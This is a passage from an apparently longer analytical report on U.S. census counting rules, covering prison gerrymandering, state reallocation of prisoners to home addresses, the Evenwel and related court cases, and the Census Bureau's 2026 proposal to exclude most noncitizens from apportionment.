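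In a 2026 letter to the Census Bureau, the Prison Policy Initiative reported that the 2020 census had put at least one prison or jail in every state in the wrong place. Most of these errors were small. In New York, however, the Bureau recorded nobody at the Adirondack prison, which holds about 300 people, and recorded roughly that many prisoners in a state forest about 175 miles away. The Bureau also seems to have counted another prison, Woodbourne, twice, the second time in an empty field next to it.

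An error like the one at Adirondack overstates the population of one legislative district and understates that of another. Counting a prison twice also inflates the state's total. These errors would also cause trouble for a state that counts prisoners at their home addresses, because it must first subtract them from the right block.

One difficulty is that the Bureau depends on the people who run the facilities. The National Research Council noted that prison administrators may refuse census takers access to inmates, citing safety, so the people who control the inmates also supply the count. When the 2020 count ended, the Bureau had no data for 43,000 of the country's 227,000 occupied group facilities, according to WXOW's *Census* (2021), a television station's report on documents from a lawsuit. That figure includes college dormitories and nursing homes. The Bureau had planned to test better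 methods for prisons in 2026, but Kajstura says that it cut the test from six sites to two and dropped group facilities.

### Services, short stays and ties to a place

All four people who defended the present rule in 2016 argued that inmates usually live and sleep at the prison. One added that the surrounding community provides services such as emergency response, some policing and upkeep of the roads visitors use. Defenders also argued that counting inmates at their home addresses would require prison staff to find and keep an address for each one and census takers to check it, and that the count might miss people in transit between prisons.

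There is good reason to count prisoners when setting a town's fire budget, because firefighters who answer calls from the prison need money for the extra work. The case is weaker for other services, since prisoners don't ride local buses or send children to local schools from the prison. Their use of services is hardly a reason to give the town more representatives, or to give a ward's remaining voters a larger say over zoning. The Census Bureau could publish separate figures for funding and representation, as it already does in a limited way when it counts overseas troops for apportionment but not in local totals.

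The practical arguments are stronger. A single rule is easier to apply, and it gives officials less opportunity to favour a party by choosing where to record people. But the Bureau has already made exceptions for pupils, patients and soldiers, so it can't defend the prison rule just by saying the rule treats everyone alike.

Critics emphasise that people often stay only briefly in the places where the census counts them, although the figures are used for ten years. According to Kajstura, the average stay in a local jail is 23 days, 42 percent of people released from state prisons in 2018 had served less than a year, and nearly three-quarters of prisoners move between facilities before they go home.

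These numbers overstate the point because they describe people leaving prison, while the census counts those who are there on one day. Suppose a prison admits 100 people a year for six months and another 100 for five years. Half of the people it releases have served only six months. But on any given day it holds about 50 people with short sentences and 500 with long ones, so 91 percent of the inmates counted in a census would be serving five years. The argument from short stays works well for jails but less well for prisons.

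Transfers matter more, because prison administrators decide on them. A prisoner moved across a state in March of a census year takes a little political weight along without having chosen to go, as an enslaved person did after a sale. Counting prisoners where they are held has this effect on representation whether or not legislators have sought prisons for that reason.

The best argument against the rule is that prisoners have almost no political connection to the place that holds them. Imprisonment doesn't change a person's voting address in any state, and the few prisoners who can vote do so by absentee ballot from home. A survey cited by Herzig asked Indiana legislators which prisoner was more truly a constituent, one held in their district with no other ties to it or one from their district held elsewhere. All 40 who replied chose the one from their district. The survey was small and covered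 only one state, but it casts doubt on the claim that legislators act as trustees for the prisoners held in their districts.

### Calvin and Davidson

Federal courts have disagreed about whether the Constitution allows local governments to count prisoners when drawing districts. In Calvin v. Jefferson County Board of Commissioners (2016), residents of a rural Florida county challenged a map on which prisoners made up almost 40 percent of one district. About 60 free residents of that district had as much representation as 100 people elsewhere in the county. A federal trial judge ruled that the map violated one person, one vote because the prisoners had no "representational nexus" with the district's commissioner, meaning that the commissioner didn't represent them in any real sense.

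Davidson v. City of Cranston (2016) concerned a Rhode Island city where prisoners made up about a quarter of one ward, so three free residents there had as much political weight as four elsewhere. The trial judge ordered the city to draw a new map without the prisoners, but a federal appeals court reversed. After the Florida ruling but before this reversal, the Supreme Court decided in Evenwel v. Abbott that states may draw districts with equal total populations. The appeals court took this to mean that a city could use the census count with prisoners included, and that elected officials should decide whether to adjust the count.

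Herzig calls the case law scant and inconclusive, but Davidson carries more weight than Calvin because it binds the federal trial courts in its region. Calvin binds no other court and was decided before the Supreme Court had ruled. The Florida judge in Calvin asked a better question, though, which was whether the people counted in a district have any relationship with the person it elects. But this test has no obvious cut-off. It is easy to apply when prisoners make up 96 percent of a ward and much harder when they make up 6 percent of a legislative district. Neither ruling stops a city from leaving prisoners out of its count.

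### The rule proposed for 2030

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to write its residence criteria into federal regulations. Most of the controversy concerns its plan to leave most noncitizens out of the count. Section 60.9 of the proposal would keep counting people in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities where they are held.

Kajstura objects that section 60.9 gives no date or period. Education Week's *Changes to Census Could Affect School Funding, Programs* (2026) reports that, under the proposal's general rule, people's usual residence would be the home where they spent the most time between 3 January and 1 April. A person who went to jail on 28 March 2030 would have spent 84 of those 89 days at home. Section 60.9 seems to require the Bureau to count that person at the jail anyway, but it doesn't specify whether one night there is enough. It most likely applies to people who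 are there on 1 April, as in 2020, and the Bureau could make this clear by adding a few words.

A deeper inconsistency would remain. In the same proposal, the Census Bureau quotes the Supreme Court's words about allegiance and enduring ties, and says that usual residence "factors in an element of allegiance". Few people have weaker ties to the place where they sleep than prisoners, since the state chose it for them and most will leave as soon as they can. If enduring ties help decide who counts as a resident, it is hard to see why prisoners should count as residents of the prison.

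The Census Bureau (2026) first asked for comments by 13 October, then moved the deadline to 2 November. It had received about 150,000 comments by then, according to Education Week, and the proposal was still pending later that month. If the Bureau adopts section 60.9, states that want to count prisoners at their home addresses for the 2030 redistricting will again have to adjust the census figures themselves.

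## What changes when prisoners are counted at their home addresses?

A state that wants to count prisoners at their home addresses has to adjust the census figures itself, a process called reallocation. This changes only the data that mapmakers use to draw districts, so it doesn't affect how many House seats the state gets.

### From prison records to a map

The Census Bureau publishes a table showing how many people it counted in correctional facilities on each census block. The state's prison department supplies a list of the people it held on 1 April, with their last known addresses. Officials match each address to a block, subtract one person from the prison's block and add one to the home block.

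Most problems arise when officials match addresses to blocks, according to the Prison Policy Initiative (2023). New York ran its list of addresses through Google's mapping software, had staff compare the results with the originals, and searched street photographs for the buildings it still could not find. It failed to place 3,465 of its 42,492 state prisoners.

Other prisoners have no usable address. The record may be blank because the person was homeless, or the address may be in another state, where the adjusting state cannot add anyone to the count. Nine states asked the federal Bureau of Prisons for federal prisoners' home addresses after the 2020 census, and none received them, according to the Redistricting Data Hub's *Statewide Prison Gerrymandering Reforms in the 2021 Redistricting Cycle* (2023). The Bureau told New Jersey that the request did not serve law enforcement.

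A state can count these people at the prison, as Colorado did, but then the prison's neighbours keep some of their extra voting weight. California and New York instead left them out of every district's population. That ends the neighbours' advantage but adds no population to the places the prisoners came from.

In *States were incredibly successful at reallocating incarcerated people to their home addresses*, Wessler and Kajstura (2024) calculated how many state prisoners each state counted at their home addresses. The table shows six of the thirteen states they covered.

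| State | State prisoners counted at home | Main reason for leaving out the rest |
|---|---|---|
| California | 99.7% | Address out of state or unknown |
| New York | 91.9% | Address could not be matched |
| Maryland | 77.0% | No address, or address out of state |
| Pennsylvania | 60.6% | State excluded some prisoners by choice |
| Montana | 45.3% | No address on record |
| Rhode Island | 41.0% | Two years or more left to serve |

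Their article emphasises a more flattering measure, the success rate among prisoners whose addresses met the state's criteria. Montana's rate is 96.3 percent because it leaves out the 1,389 prisoners, nearly half the total, who had no address on record. Maryland's 84.8 percent counts such people as failures, so the two rates can't be compared. The share of all state prisoners is the better measure.

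### Leaving prisoners out

A county or city can instead remove prisoners from its figures. Michigan has required this of its counties and cities since 1966 or earlier. Removal suits local governments because most people in a state prison come from elsewhere and have no home address in the town where they could be counted. Without its prisoners, Anamosa, Iowa, would have about 4,200 people, and each of its four wards would need about 1,050. The few free residents of Ward 2 could then no longer elect a council member by themselves. Wilmington, Delaware, counts prisoners who last lived in the city at their old addresses and leaves out the others, according to Law360's *The Push To End 'Prison Gerrymandering' Gains Momentum*.

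The Constitution allows states to remove prisoners from the count when they apportion their legislatures. *Wisconsin's 3/5 Compromise* (Johnson, 2021) quotes the Supreme Court's statement in Burns v. Richardson (1966) that states need not include people "denied the vote for conviction of crime."

Herzig objects that removing prisoners from the count does nothing for the communities that lost people to prison. Whether that is a fault depends on what the count is for. Suppose a state has a million people and ten districts, and one district contains a prison with 10,000 inmates. Half of the inmates come from one city district, and the rest come evenly from the other eight districts. The table shows how many free residents the prison district and the city district would have under each rule.

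| Rule | Prison district | City district |
|---|---|---|
| Count prisoners at the prison | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Remove prisoners | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Reallocate prisoners | 100,000 | 95,000 |

Removing prisoners from the count gives all free residents the same weight, as leaving out enslaved people entirely would have done. Reallocating them to their home addresses gives free residents of the city district about 5 percent more weight than those of the prison district, because 5,000 absent prisoners count toward the city district's population. Removal is the better remedy if only equality among free residents matters, but reallocation is better if prisoners themselves have a claim to representation, as campaigners believe. Prison Policy Initiative's *Two timely explainers about prison gerrymandering* says that everyone should count and that the question is where to count prisoners.

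### Which states have acted

Four states passed reallocation laws in time for redistricting after the 2010 census, but only New York and Maryland applied them then, according to the Prison Policy Initiative (2021). Thirteen states reallocated prisoners for their legislative maps after 2020. Herzig counted sixteen states with reallocation rules by February 2026, after Illinois, Maine and Minnesota passed laws for the 2030 cycle. Ten of the sixteen also reallocate for congressional districts.

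Fourteen of the sixteen states that count prisoners at their home addresses now do so by law. In Pennsylvania and Rhode Island, redistricting commissions adopted the change for one cycle, and later commissions could drop it.

Advocates often give a total of nineteen states, but three of them do less than the rest. Michigan's rule covers only local districts, and Tennessee only allows its counties to leave prisoners out. Massachusetts draws its maps from unadjusted figures but avoids relying on prisoners to bring a district up to the required size (Kajstura, *Quick-reference chart*). Michigan may go further. Reiter wrote in *Where People Call Home Should Count* (November 2026) that a coalition there would make statewide reform a priority for the 2027 legislative session.

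The rules differ widely between Maryland and Pennsylvania. Maryland's 2010 law covers congressional, state, county and city districts and applies to prisoners regardless of sentence length. After the 2020 census, the state counted 15,242 prisoners at home. It counted 2,793 others at the prison because they had no usable address, and excluded 1,821 from other states, which reduced its redistricting population to 6,175,403.

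Pennsylvania's commission voted in August 2021 to count prisoners at their home addresses, for state legislative maps only. It cited a state law that keeps a prisoner's voting residence at his last registered or known address. Prison Policy Initiative's *What are states saying about their experience addressing prison gerrymandering* reproduces the commission's reasoning that it should count prisoners where they could vote "if able". But LAist's *More states are trying not to fill voting districts with prisoners* reports that the commission then limited the change to people whose minimum sentences would end before the 2030 census. It still counted everyone else at the prison, so the state's total did not change.

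The limit fits poorly with the commission's own reasoning, since the same rule determines voting residence for a person serving twenty years and a person serving five. It does address the Census Bureau's argument that people live where they sleep, which is stronger for someone who will be in prison for the whole decade.

### What the adjusted maps changed

In the twelve states that published adjusted data, reallocation removed 348,320 people from the counts at prisons, according to the Redistricting Data Hub. States counted 314,108 of them at home addresses and the other 34,212 in no district. The total is about 0.3 percent of those states' population, so the effect can be large only in districts with many prisoners.

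Allegany County in western Maryland is one such place. The census counted 68,106 people there, including 4,302 on blocks containing the county's three prisons. About 72 percent of the people on those blocks were Black, compared with 5 percent in the rest of the county. The adjustment lowered the county's count by 2,254. Nearly 2,000 people were still counted at the prisons, presumably including the inmates of the federal one.

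District 1B, one of the county's state legislative districts, has 44,733 people by the adjusted figures, which is within the legal limit. By census figures it has 47,008, about 1,000 too many. Mapmakers using census data would have had to move some of its free residents to another district, which would have given more weight to the votes of those who remained.

The Redistricting Data Hub found the same problem elsewhere. In seven of the thirteen states, at least one legislative map would have broken the usual 10 percent limit if judged by census figures. The adjustment was therefore large enough to affect where the lines went. Without it, the states would not necessarily have had unlawful maps, since their mapmakers would have drawn different lines.

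Congressional districts are much larger, and the changes in them are smaller. In California, the districts that gained people from reallocation grew by an average of 0.34 percent, and the others shrank by an average of 0.84 percent, according to PPIC, a California research institute. Ordinary redistricting moves far more people. Pennsylvania drew its congressional districts from unadjusted census figures, and their populations differed by no more than two people on that count. On the adjusted figures, the largest and smallest would differ by 7,818 people, or about 1 percent.

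Researchers have found little effect on the balance between the parties. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Could a Recount of Prisoners Affect Elections* (2012), the redistricting expert Justin Levitt said that reallocation changes what districts look like without making them more Democratic or Republican. In Herzig's simulations of eleven other states, counting prisoners at home added an average of 0.2 Democratic districts per state, and the median state gained none.

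Prisoners can't vote, so counting them at home changes district boundaries but not vote totals. City districts then need slightly fewer free residents, but many of those districts are already safely Democratic. In Georgia, reallocation made the most Democratic districts even more Democratic, which wasted some of the party's potential gain. Herzig notes that real mapmakers, unlike the simulations, can choose lines that favour a party.

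*Redistricting and Incarceration*, a study of New York's legislative elections from 2002 to 2020, found that the state's ban altered electoral dynamics. Those dynamics can change even if neither party gains seats.

The racial effects look larger, though the best evidence comes from simulations. Herzig's computer-drawn maps had more Black-majority districts when prisoners were counted at home, but showed no clear pattern for Latinos. Texas gained two Latino-majority districts on average, while New Mexico lost 1.8 because reallocation there mainly added Latinos to districts where they already had large majorities. Actual gains for a neighbourhood can be modest. Pennsylvania's adjustment added 692 people, nearly all of them Black, to six Philadelphia neighbourhoods with a population of 75,449.

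### Fletcher v. Lamone

In Fletcher v. Lamone, a group of Black voters challenged Maryland's first congressional map based on adjusted population counts. They argued that the state could not change the census figures the way it did, and that it was inconsistent to count prisoners at their home addresses while leaving students and soldiers where the Census Bureau had counted them.

A three-judge federal court rejected the challenge in December 2011. It held that a state may correct census figures for congressional districts if it does so systematically, and found that Maryland had. The judges also thought that prisoners differ from students and soldiers, who can vote and take part in community life where they live. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without a full opinion.

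The ruling allows a state to count prisoners at their home addresses, just as Davidson, the Rhode Island case, allows a city to count them at the prison.

### Objections from places with prisons

Some Republicans see reallocation as a way to help Democrats. In The Hill's *After census, states move to count prisoners at home*, Jason Torchinsky, general counsel to the National Republican Redistricting Trust, said that it moves non-voters into urban areas so that Democrats can elect more representatives with fewer actual voters. He is partly right about the numbers, since in the ten-district example the city district elects its member with 95,000 free residents after reallocation. But under the census rule, the prison district elects its member with only 90,000, because a prison concentrates people from many places. The studies of party effects also give little reason to expect Democrats to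 gain.

Torchinsky also complains that prisons depend on local communities for water, power and health care, and that losing population makes it harder for local representatives to seek outside support. Kajstura, in *An end to prison gerrymandering* (2026), replies that ending the practice doesn't affect funding for cities or counties. That is convincing when a state does the reallocation, because it changes only the copy of the data used for redistricting. A grant formula based on census figures would still use the original count.

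The reply is weaker if the Census Bureau changes its own count. Herzig says the effect on federal funding would be small because the formulas depend on many things besides population. But prisoners can make up more than half of a small town's census population, so such a town could lose money from a programme that pays per resident.

Officials also worry about the work involved. When Pennsylvania's commission debated reallocation, Kerry Benninghoff, the Republican leader of the state House, warned that it would further delay maps already held up by late census data. Thirteen states still reallocated prisoners that cycle, although Montana's missing addresses show that a state has to improve its prison records years in advance.

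### A federal rule

Only a federal rule could count a prisoner held in one state at a home address in another. The Regulatory Review's *Solving the Problem of Prison Gerrymandering* argues for a federal rule because current laws are inconsistent. The House passed such a rule in 2021 as part of the For the People Act, a larger voting bill that stalled in the Senate.

The current proposal is the *End Prison Gerrymandering Act* (H.R. 7375, U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), sponsored by Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina. It would require the census to count prisoners at their "last usual place of residence before incarceration", starting in 2030. The bill covers federal and state prisons, local jails and youth detention centres. It would also amend the 1929 apportionment law so that states must use those addresses when they draw congressional districts.

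The bill would solve the problem of federal prisoners, since the Census Bureau could count someone from Baltimore in Baltimore even if the prison was in West Virginia. It would also affect how many House seats each state gets, though probably very little. It has no provision for separate funding figures.

### The vote stays where it was

Neither reallocation nor H.R. 7375 lets anyone vote from prison. Counting a man from North Philadelphia at home while he is held in a distant state prison adds weight to his old neighbours' votes, including those of neighbours who want him imprisoned for longer. He may still be better off than when he was counted at the prison. Herzig reports that any help prisoners get from legislators comes mostly from representatives of their home areas. Those representatives are also more likely to have his family among their constituents.

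Counting prisoners at home takes some power away from the prison department, which can no longer shift political weight by transferring them. But most of the state laws don't cover local jails, and some prisoners are still counted where the state holds them. Maryland counted 2,793 prisoners this way because they had no usable address.

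## Should districts hold equal numbers of people or of eligible voters?

Laws that count prisoners at home are based on the view that districts should hold equal numbers of people, including people who cannot vote. Some voters have argued in court that districts should hold equal numbers of eligible voters instead. The Supreme Court lets states draw districts by total population but has never decided whether they must do so.

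### One person, one vote

For most of the country's history, federal courts refused to judge how states drew legislative districts. In the early 1960s many states still used maps based on where people had lived around 1900, so the growing cities and suburbs had far fewer legislators than their populations warranted. Rural legislators had little reason to pass new maps because they might lose their seats.

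The Supreme Court changed course in 1962, when it ruled in Baker v. Carr that voters could sue over a Tennessee map from 1901. In 1964, Wesberry v. Sanders required equal districts for the House of Representatives, and Reynolds v. Sims required them for both chambers of state legislatures. Reynolds came from Alabama, where some state senators represented about 41 times as many people as others.

Congressional districts within a state must now be almost exactly equal. For state and local districts, courts look at the maximum deviation, which is the gap between the largest and smallest districts as a share of the average. A gap under 10 percent is normally lawful.

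The opinions behind the new rule of "one person, one vote" contained two different ideas. In Wesberry, the U.S. Supreme Court held that one person's vote in a congressional election should be worth as much as another's, as nearly as practicable, but it also said that the House should give equal representation to equal numbers of people. Reynolds also used both ideas, and at one point it spoke of districts with an identical number of "residents, or citizens, or voters". *One Person, One Vote* (1994), a law review article, points out that Reynolds never distinguished among the three. In many states this hardly mattered, because eligible voters were spread out in much the same way as everyone else.

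### When the two ideas conflict

Suppose a city elects two council members. Its northern and southern halves each have 100,000 people. In the north 70,000 can vote, but in the south only 35,000 can, because more of the residents are children or noncitizens. The table compares a map that gives the districts equal numbers of people with one that gives them equal numbers of eligible voters. The second map has to move part of the north into the southern district.

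| Map | Northern district | Southern district |
|---|---|---|
| Equal people | 100,000 people, 70,000 voters | 100,000 people, 35,000 voters |
| Equal voters | 75,000 people, 52,500 voters | 125,000 people, 52,500 voters |

On the first map, a southern vote counts twice as much as a northern one. On the second, all votes count equally, but the southern member represents 50,000 more people than the northern member. In the formula from the first section, the weight of each non-voter (w) is one for the first map and zero for the second.

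A third map would satisfy both rules. If each district took half of the north and half of the south, each would have 100,000 people and 52,500 voters. But southerners would be a third of the voters in each district, and if the city voted along neighbourhood lines, the north would choose both members. Equalising both people and voters often means splitting up areas where many non-voters live.

### Hawaii and Los Angeles

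The U.S. Supreme Court first had to deal with the difference in *Burns v. Richardson* (1966). Hawaii apportioned its legislature by registered voters, and it had a large military population, mostly unregistered and concentrated in parts of Oahu. The table shows how many of the 51 seats in the state's lower house each area would get under the two bases, using 1960 figures.

| Area | Seats by total population | Seats by registered voters |
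|---|---|---|
| All of Oahu | 40 | 37 |
| Oahu's 9th and 10th districts | 11 | 6 |
| Oahu's 15th and 16th districts | 8 | 10 |

Military personnel are partly a controlled population, since the armed forces decide where to station them. At one point in the Second World War they made up about half of Hawaii's population. Counting them in full would have given permanent residents near a base much more voting power than those elsewhere, and the military could have changed that power by moving its units.

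The Court allowed Hawaii's plan. It said that states did not have to count foreigners, temporary residents or people who had lost the vote for a crime, and that including or excluding them was a choice about the nature of representation. But it was wary of basing districts on registered voters, because officials could discourage a group from registering and so reduce its seats. Registration could also jump in one election because of a popular candidate or even the weather, and Hawaii used the figures from a single election for up to ten years.

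The Court approved the plan only because it gave roughly the same result as counting the state's citizens. Citizens include children, so Burns does not establish that a state may count only people old enough to vote, although the Court hinted that it may.

Garza v. County of Los Angeles (1990) arose after a federal court found that the county's five supervisors had deliberately split its Hispanic population among their districts and ordered a new map with a mostly Hispanic district. The new districts differed in total population by less than 1 percent, but their numbers of adult citizens were less equal. The county objected that, because many Hispanic residents were not citizens, each vote in the new district would carry too much weight.

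The appeals court rejected this argument. Burns let states consider the number of voters but did not require it, and California law called for equal total populations. The judges added that if districts had equal numbers of voters, everyone in a district with many non-voters, including its voters, would have to share their supervisor with more people. Noncitizens and children could also ask the government for help, and the county provided some noncitizens with emergency and pregnancy care. One judge disagreed with part of the decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

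### Evenwel v. Abbott

In *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Texas Senate map adopted after the 2010 census. The districts had a maximum deviation of 8.04 percent in total population but more than 40 percent in eligible voters. A vote in the district with the fewest eligible voters therefore had more than 1.4 times the weight of a vote in the district with the most.

Sue Evenwel and Edward Pfenninger lived in districts with unusually many eligible voters. They argued that the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause gave every eligible voter the right to an equal vote, so Texas had to equalise the number of adult citizens in each district. Texas could estimate those numbers from the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The state answered that it could equalise either total population or eligible voters. The federal government supported the Texas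 map but asked the justices not to decide whether a state could count only eligible voters.

All eight justices ruled for Texas, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for six of them. She began with the House of Representatives, whose seats the Constitution has always divided among the states by a count that includes people without a vote. In 1866, Congress considered dividing the seats by the number of voters instead and chose not to. Ginsburg quoted Senator Jacob Howard, who introduced the final version of the Fourteenth Amendment: "Numbers, not voters; numbers, not property; this is the theory of the Constitution." She reasoned that the amendment could not prescribe total population for Congress and also forbid states to use it for their own legislatures.

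Ginsburg wrote that for every sentence the plaintiffs could quote from the Court's earlier cases about equal votes, someone could quote another about equal representation. The Court had also consistently judged maps by total population, even in Gaffney v. Cummings (1973), where it noted that "census persons" are not voters. All 50 states used total population, and she saw no reason to disturb a system that worked.

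Samuel Alito agreed with the result but rejected the comparison with Congress because House seats are unequal. Wyoming's one member represented fewer than 570,000 people, and Montana's represented nearly a million. Alito also thought that Ginsburg had read a theory of representation into what was really a struggle for power. She had quoted Alexander Hamilton as saying that every individual has an equal right to the protection of government. Hamilton was arguing about the Senate, and Madison recorded him calling the dispute "a contest for power, not for liberty." Alito added that Blaine, whom Ginsburg also quoted, opposed counting voters mainly because it would shift seats among the loyal states.

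Alito is right about the motives. Delegates who wanted a full count of enslaved people in 1787 were not trying to represent them. But Ginsburg only had to show that states may draw districts by total population, and the text of the Fourteenth Amendment is good evidence of that, whatever its supporters' motives were.

The plaintiffs' supporters had a better objection to the comparison with dividing House seats among the states. Each state controls who may vote, so dividing House seats by number of voters would have rewarded any state that enlarged its electorate, as Blaine warned in 1866. A county cannot change the voting age for its state's legislature, so that reason for counting everyone does not apply within a state. Ginsburg answered that Wesberry had already applied the total-population principle within states, but that case concerned a map that ignored population growth, and the Court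 did not have to choose between people and voters. The objection removes one reason for states to count everyone, but it does not show that the Constitution forbids them to.

Clarence Thomas thought that the Constitution left states free to choose between equal votes and equal representation, and that the Court had never given a sound basis for its one-person-one-vote rule. In his view, a state could count all its residents or only its voters, or use a different base for each chamber of its legislature. The other seven justices left open whether a state may draw districts with equal numbers of eligible voters.

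### The argument for counting everyone

Ginsburg's argument about fairness does not depend on the history. Its first premise is that legislators serve everyone in their districts, both by making laws that bind them and by helping them with problems such as delayed benefits. The second is that people without a vote need this service as much as voters do, since children, for example, have an obvious interest in good schools. The third is that a legislator's attention is limited, so people in a more populous district each get less of it. If these premises are true, equal populations give everyone a fair share of representation.

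The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Legislators may serve people who cannot vote, but they have less reason to, because those people cannot vote them out. The plaintiffs also pointed out that nobody has a constitutional right to equal access to a legislator. Ginsburg replied that a state may still want to provide it.

A state could also deal with unequal workloads by drawing districts with equal numbers of voters and giving legislators with more residents a larger staff. The extra staff could answer letters and sort out benefit claims, but they could not cast votes. In the example city, a map with equal numbers of voters reduces the south's influence over the council even if the southern member has twice as many assistants.

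The argument for equal total population is strongest where voters want roughly what their non-voting neighbours need. Legislators who try to please those voters will also serve the non-voters, and giving the district more weight helps both.

### The argument for counting eligible voters

The opposing argument is that only voters can remove a legislator, and citizens should have equal shares of that power. Counting people who cannot vote gives them no share of it and increases the share of the voters who live near them, who may want something quite different. On this view, a map with equal populations makes non-voters look represented when their numbers add to other people's power.

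Slavery is the clearest example, because the three-fifths clause gave slaveholding states extra votes in Congress that they could use against the enslaved people they counted. Lawyers who supported the Texas plaintiffs also relied on the debates of 1866, in which Senator John Sherman of Ohio said that if some people were unfit to vote for themselves, "their neighbors ought not to vote for them." Congress put a version of this principle into the Reduction Clause, which takes seats from a state that keeps adult male citizens from voting.

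One reply is that counting eligible voters does not equalise the power of a vote. A person's chance of deciding an election depends far more on how close it is than on whether the district has 35,000 or 70,000 voters. Districts with equal numbers of eligible voters can also cast very unequal numbers of ballots, because turnout differs. This only partly answers the complaint, because 35,000 southerners in the example, as a group, still choose as many council members as 70,000 northerners, however close the races are.

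Another reply is that counting only eligible voters would exclude too many people. Most supporters talk about noncitizens, but roughly three-quarters of the residents who cannot vote are children. A state that objected only to counting noncitizens could count citizens of all ages instead.

### Are children and noncitizens like enslaved people?

Whether counting non-voters harms them depends on what their voting neighbours want and on whether someone profits from keeping them there without a vote.

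| Group | Who decides where they live | Do nearby voters share their interests? | How long are they without a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people before 1865 | Their owners | Owners wanted to keep them enslaved | Normally for life |
| Black southerners after disenfranchisement | Mostly themselves, within severe limits | Most white voters wanted to keep them from voting | Often for life |
| Children | Their parents | Usually, since their parents can often vote | Until eighteen |
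| Noncitizens | Mostly themselves | Often, especially if relatives can vote | Until they become citizens, which may be never |

Counting children adds weight to other people's votes, as counting enslaved people did. The similarity is only arithmetical, because parents live with their children and have a duty to look after them. Childless neighbours also gain some weight, and they may not want to pay for schools, but this is a much smaller problem than enslaved people being represented by their owners.

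Noncitizens are a harder case. Many live in families with citizens. By one estimate, 5.2 million children in the United States lived with at least one undocumented parent, and 4.5 million of them were born citizens. In some of these families, the first person able to vote will be a child who turns eighteen. Until then, the voters nearby may be relatives or people in similar circumstances.

But some noncitizens live among voters whose interests oppose theirs. Suppose a rural district has a few thousand farm owners who can vote and many more foreign farmworkers who cannot. If the owners want low wages and weak safety rules, counting the workers gives the owners more power to get them. If the workers' visas also tie them to one employer, the comparison with slavery becomes closer, though the workers can still leave the country and cannot be sold.

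The plaintiffs' supporters compare today's noncitizens with the freedmen whom southern states kept from voting after the Civil War. In 1866 members of Congress expected nearly all foreigners to become citizens within about five years, so most would be able to vote before the next census. Roscoe Conkling argued that they should be counted because they lacked the vote only temporarily. Other members argued that husbands and fathers voted on behalf of women and children. Neither argument applied to adult male citizens who were denied the vote, and the Reduction Clause called for reducing a state's count in proportion to their number.

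Many noncitizens now wait much longer than five years to vote, and some never can. But a state could avoid losing seats under the Reduction Clause by letting its citizens vote. A Texas county cannot make anyone a citizen, so if noncitizens were removed from its count, it would lose seats with no way to regain them. The noncitizens would still have no vote, and their relatives' votes would count for less.

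A state has more options than a county. The same lawyers suggested that a state could leave non-voting noncitizens out of the count but let some long-term residents vote in state elections before they become citizens. At least 22 states and territories allowed some noncitizens to vote in the nineteenth century. The compromise would be closer to the principle of the Reduction Clause than only removing noncitizens from the count, because some noncitizens would get a vote.

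### Who would gain seats

Counting eligible voters would move seats from places with many children and noncitizens to places with older populations and few immigrants. In Hidalgo County, Texas, on the Mexican border, about 82 percent of residents are citizens and a little over 30 percent are under eighteen. Since most of the children are citizens, only about 52 percent of residents are adult citizens, compared with about 71 percent nationally. In a legislature where the average district matched the national figure, the county would lose about a quarter of its seats, because children and noncitizens each make up a larger share of its population than of the nation's.

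Jowei Chen and Nicholas Stephanopoulos used computer-drawn maps to compare the two methods in several states, and found that switching from people to eligible voters would have the largest combined racial and partisan effects in Texas. Hispanic areas there would lose representation because they have younger populations and more noncitizens. Republicans would probably gain seats, but fewer than the population figures alone might suggest, because they could already win some of the districts that would change.

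Burns shows that the areas that gain need not differ in party or race from those that lose. In Hawaii, counting registered voters gave the smaller islands more representation and Oahu less. Within Oahu, it gave civilian neighbourhoods more and those near military bases less. Any group of non-voters concentrated in a few places can have this effect.

In 2016, the laws or constitutions of ten states allowed them to exclude some groups from the population count used to draw their own legislative districts. Hawaii, Kansas and Washington excluded certain nonresidents, such as military personnel from other states. California, Delaware, Maryland and New York excluded some prisoners from out of state. The constitutions of Maine and Nebraska allowed them to exclude noncitizens, but the federal government said neither provision could operate as written.

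Evenwel left open whether states may draw districts by eligible voters, but by early 2024 no state or local government was known to have done so after the 2020 census. One reason is probably a lack of data. The 2020 census did not ask about citizenship, and survey estimates are unreliable for the small areas that mapmakers combine into districts. Alito likewise called total population more reliable and harder to manipulate than figures on eligible voters. The Census Bureau's 2026 proposal to leave most noncitizens out of the national count could reduce the data problem. A state that kept using the census total might then exclude most noncitizens from its own district counts without deciding to change its method.

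## Can the United States leave noncitizens out of the apportionment count?

No American census has left residents out of the apportionment base because of their immigration status. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to do so in 2030. It would count citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders) but leave out other foreign citizens living in the country, including unauthorised immigrants, foreign students, people on temporary work visas, asylum seekers, and refugees who do not yet have a green card. The California Attorney General's Office, which opposes the rule, puts this group at roughly 16.1 million people, around 3 million of them in California, in *Attorney General Bonta Co-Leads Multistate Fight Against Trump Administration’s Threats* (2026).

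### What the rule would change

The Bureau might still count people whose legal status it considers close enough to permanent residence, according to PJ Media's *Trump Administration Moves to Redefine Who Counts for Congressional Representation* (2026). It also plans to keep publishing separate population figures for federal funding programmes, so the rule would mainly affect House seats and electoral votes.

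To carry out the rule, the Bureau would have to know each person's legal status. It can't subtract an estimate, because the Supreme Court held in 1999 that the Census Act forbids statistical sampling for apportionment. The Bureau is considering records from Homeland Security, the Treasury and other agencies, and has asked whether the census form should include a question about legal status. But someone who crossed the border unseen may not be in any immigration file, and a citizen can be hard to find in the records if a clerk misspelled their name. In Utah v. Evans (2002), the Court let the Bureau fill gaps in the count by inference, partly because this involved a tiny share of the population, whereas the rule would leave out about 5 percent.

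The proposal would also change where the census counts everyone else. *The proposal* (2026), on the campaign site Hands Off Our Census, quotes the new definition of usual residence as the home where a person has "lawfully spent the greatest number of days" between 3 January and 1 April. Tax records should support a person's answer. The census would still count prisoners at the prison.

Suppose a retired couple live in Florida from January to March and in Ohio the rest of the year. The present rule counts them in Ohio, where they sleep most of the time. The new rule would count them in Florida, although their tax returns probably give the Ohio address. Six former Bureau directors pointed out that the address on a return may also be a post office box or a tax preparer's office, according to Talking Points Memo's *Former Census Directors Issue Rare Rebuke of Controversial Rule*.

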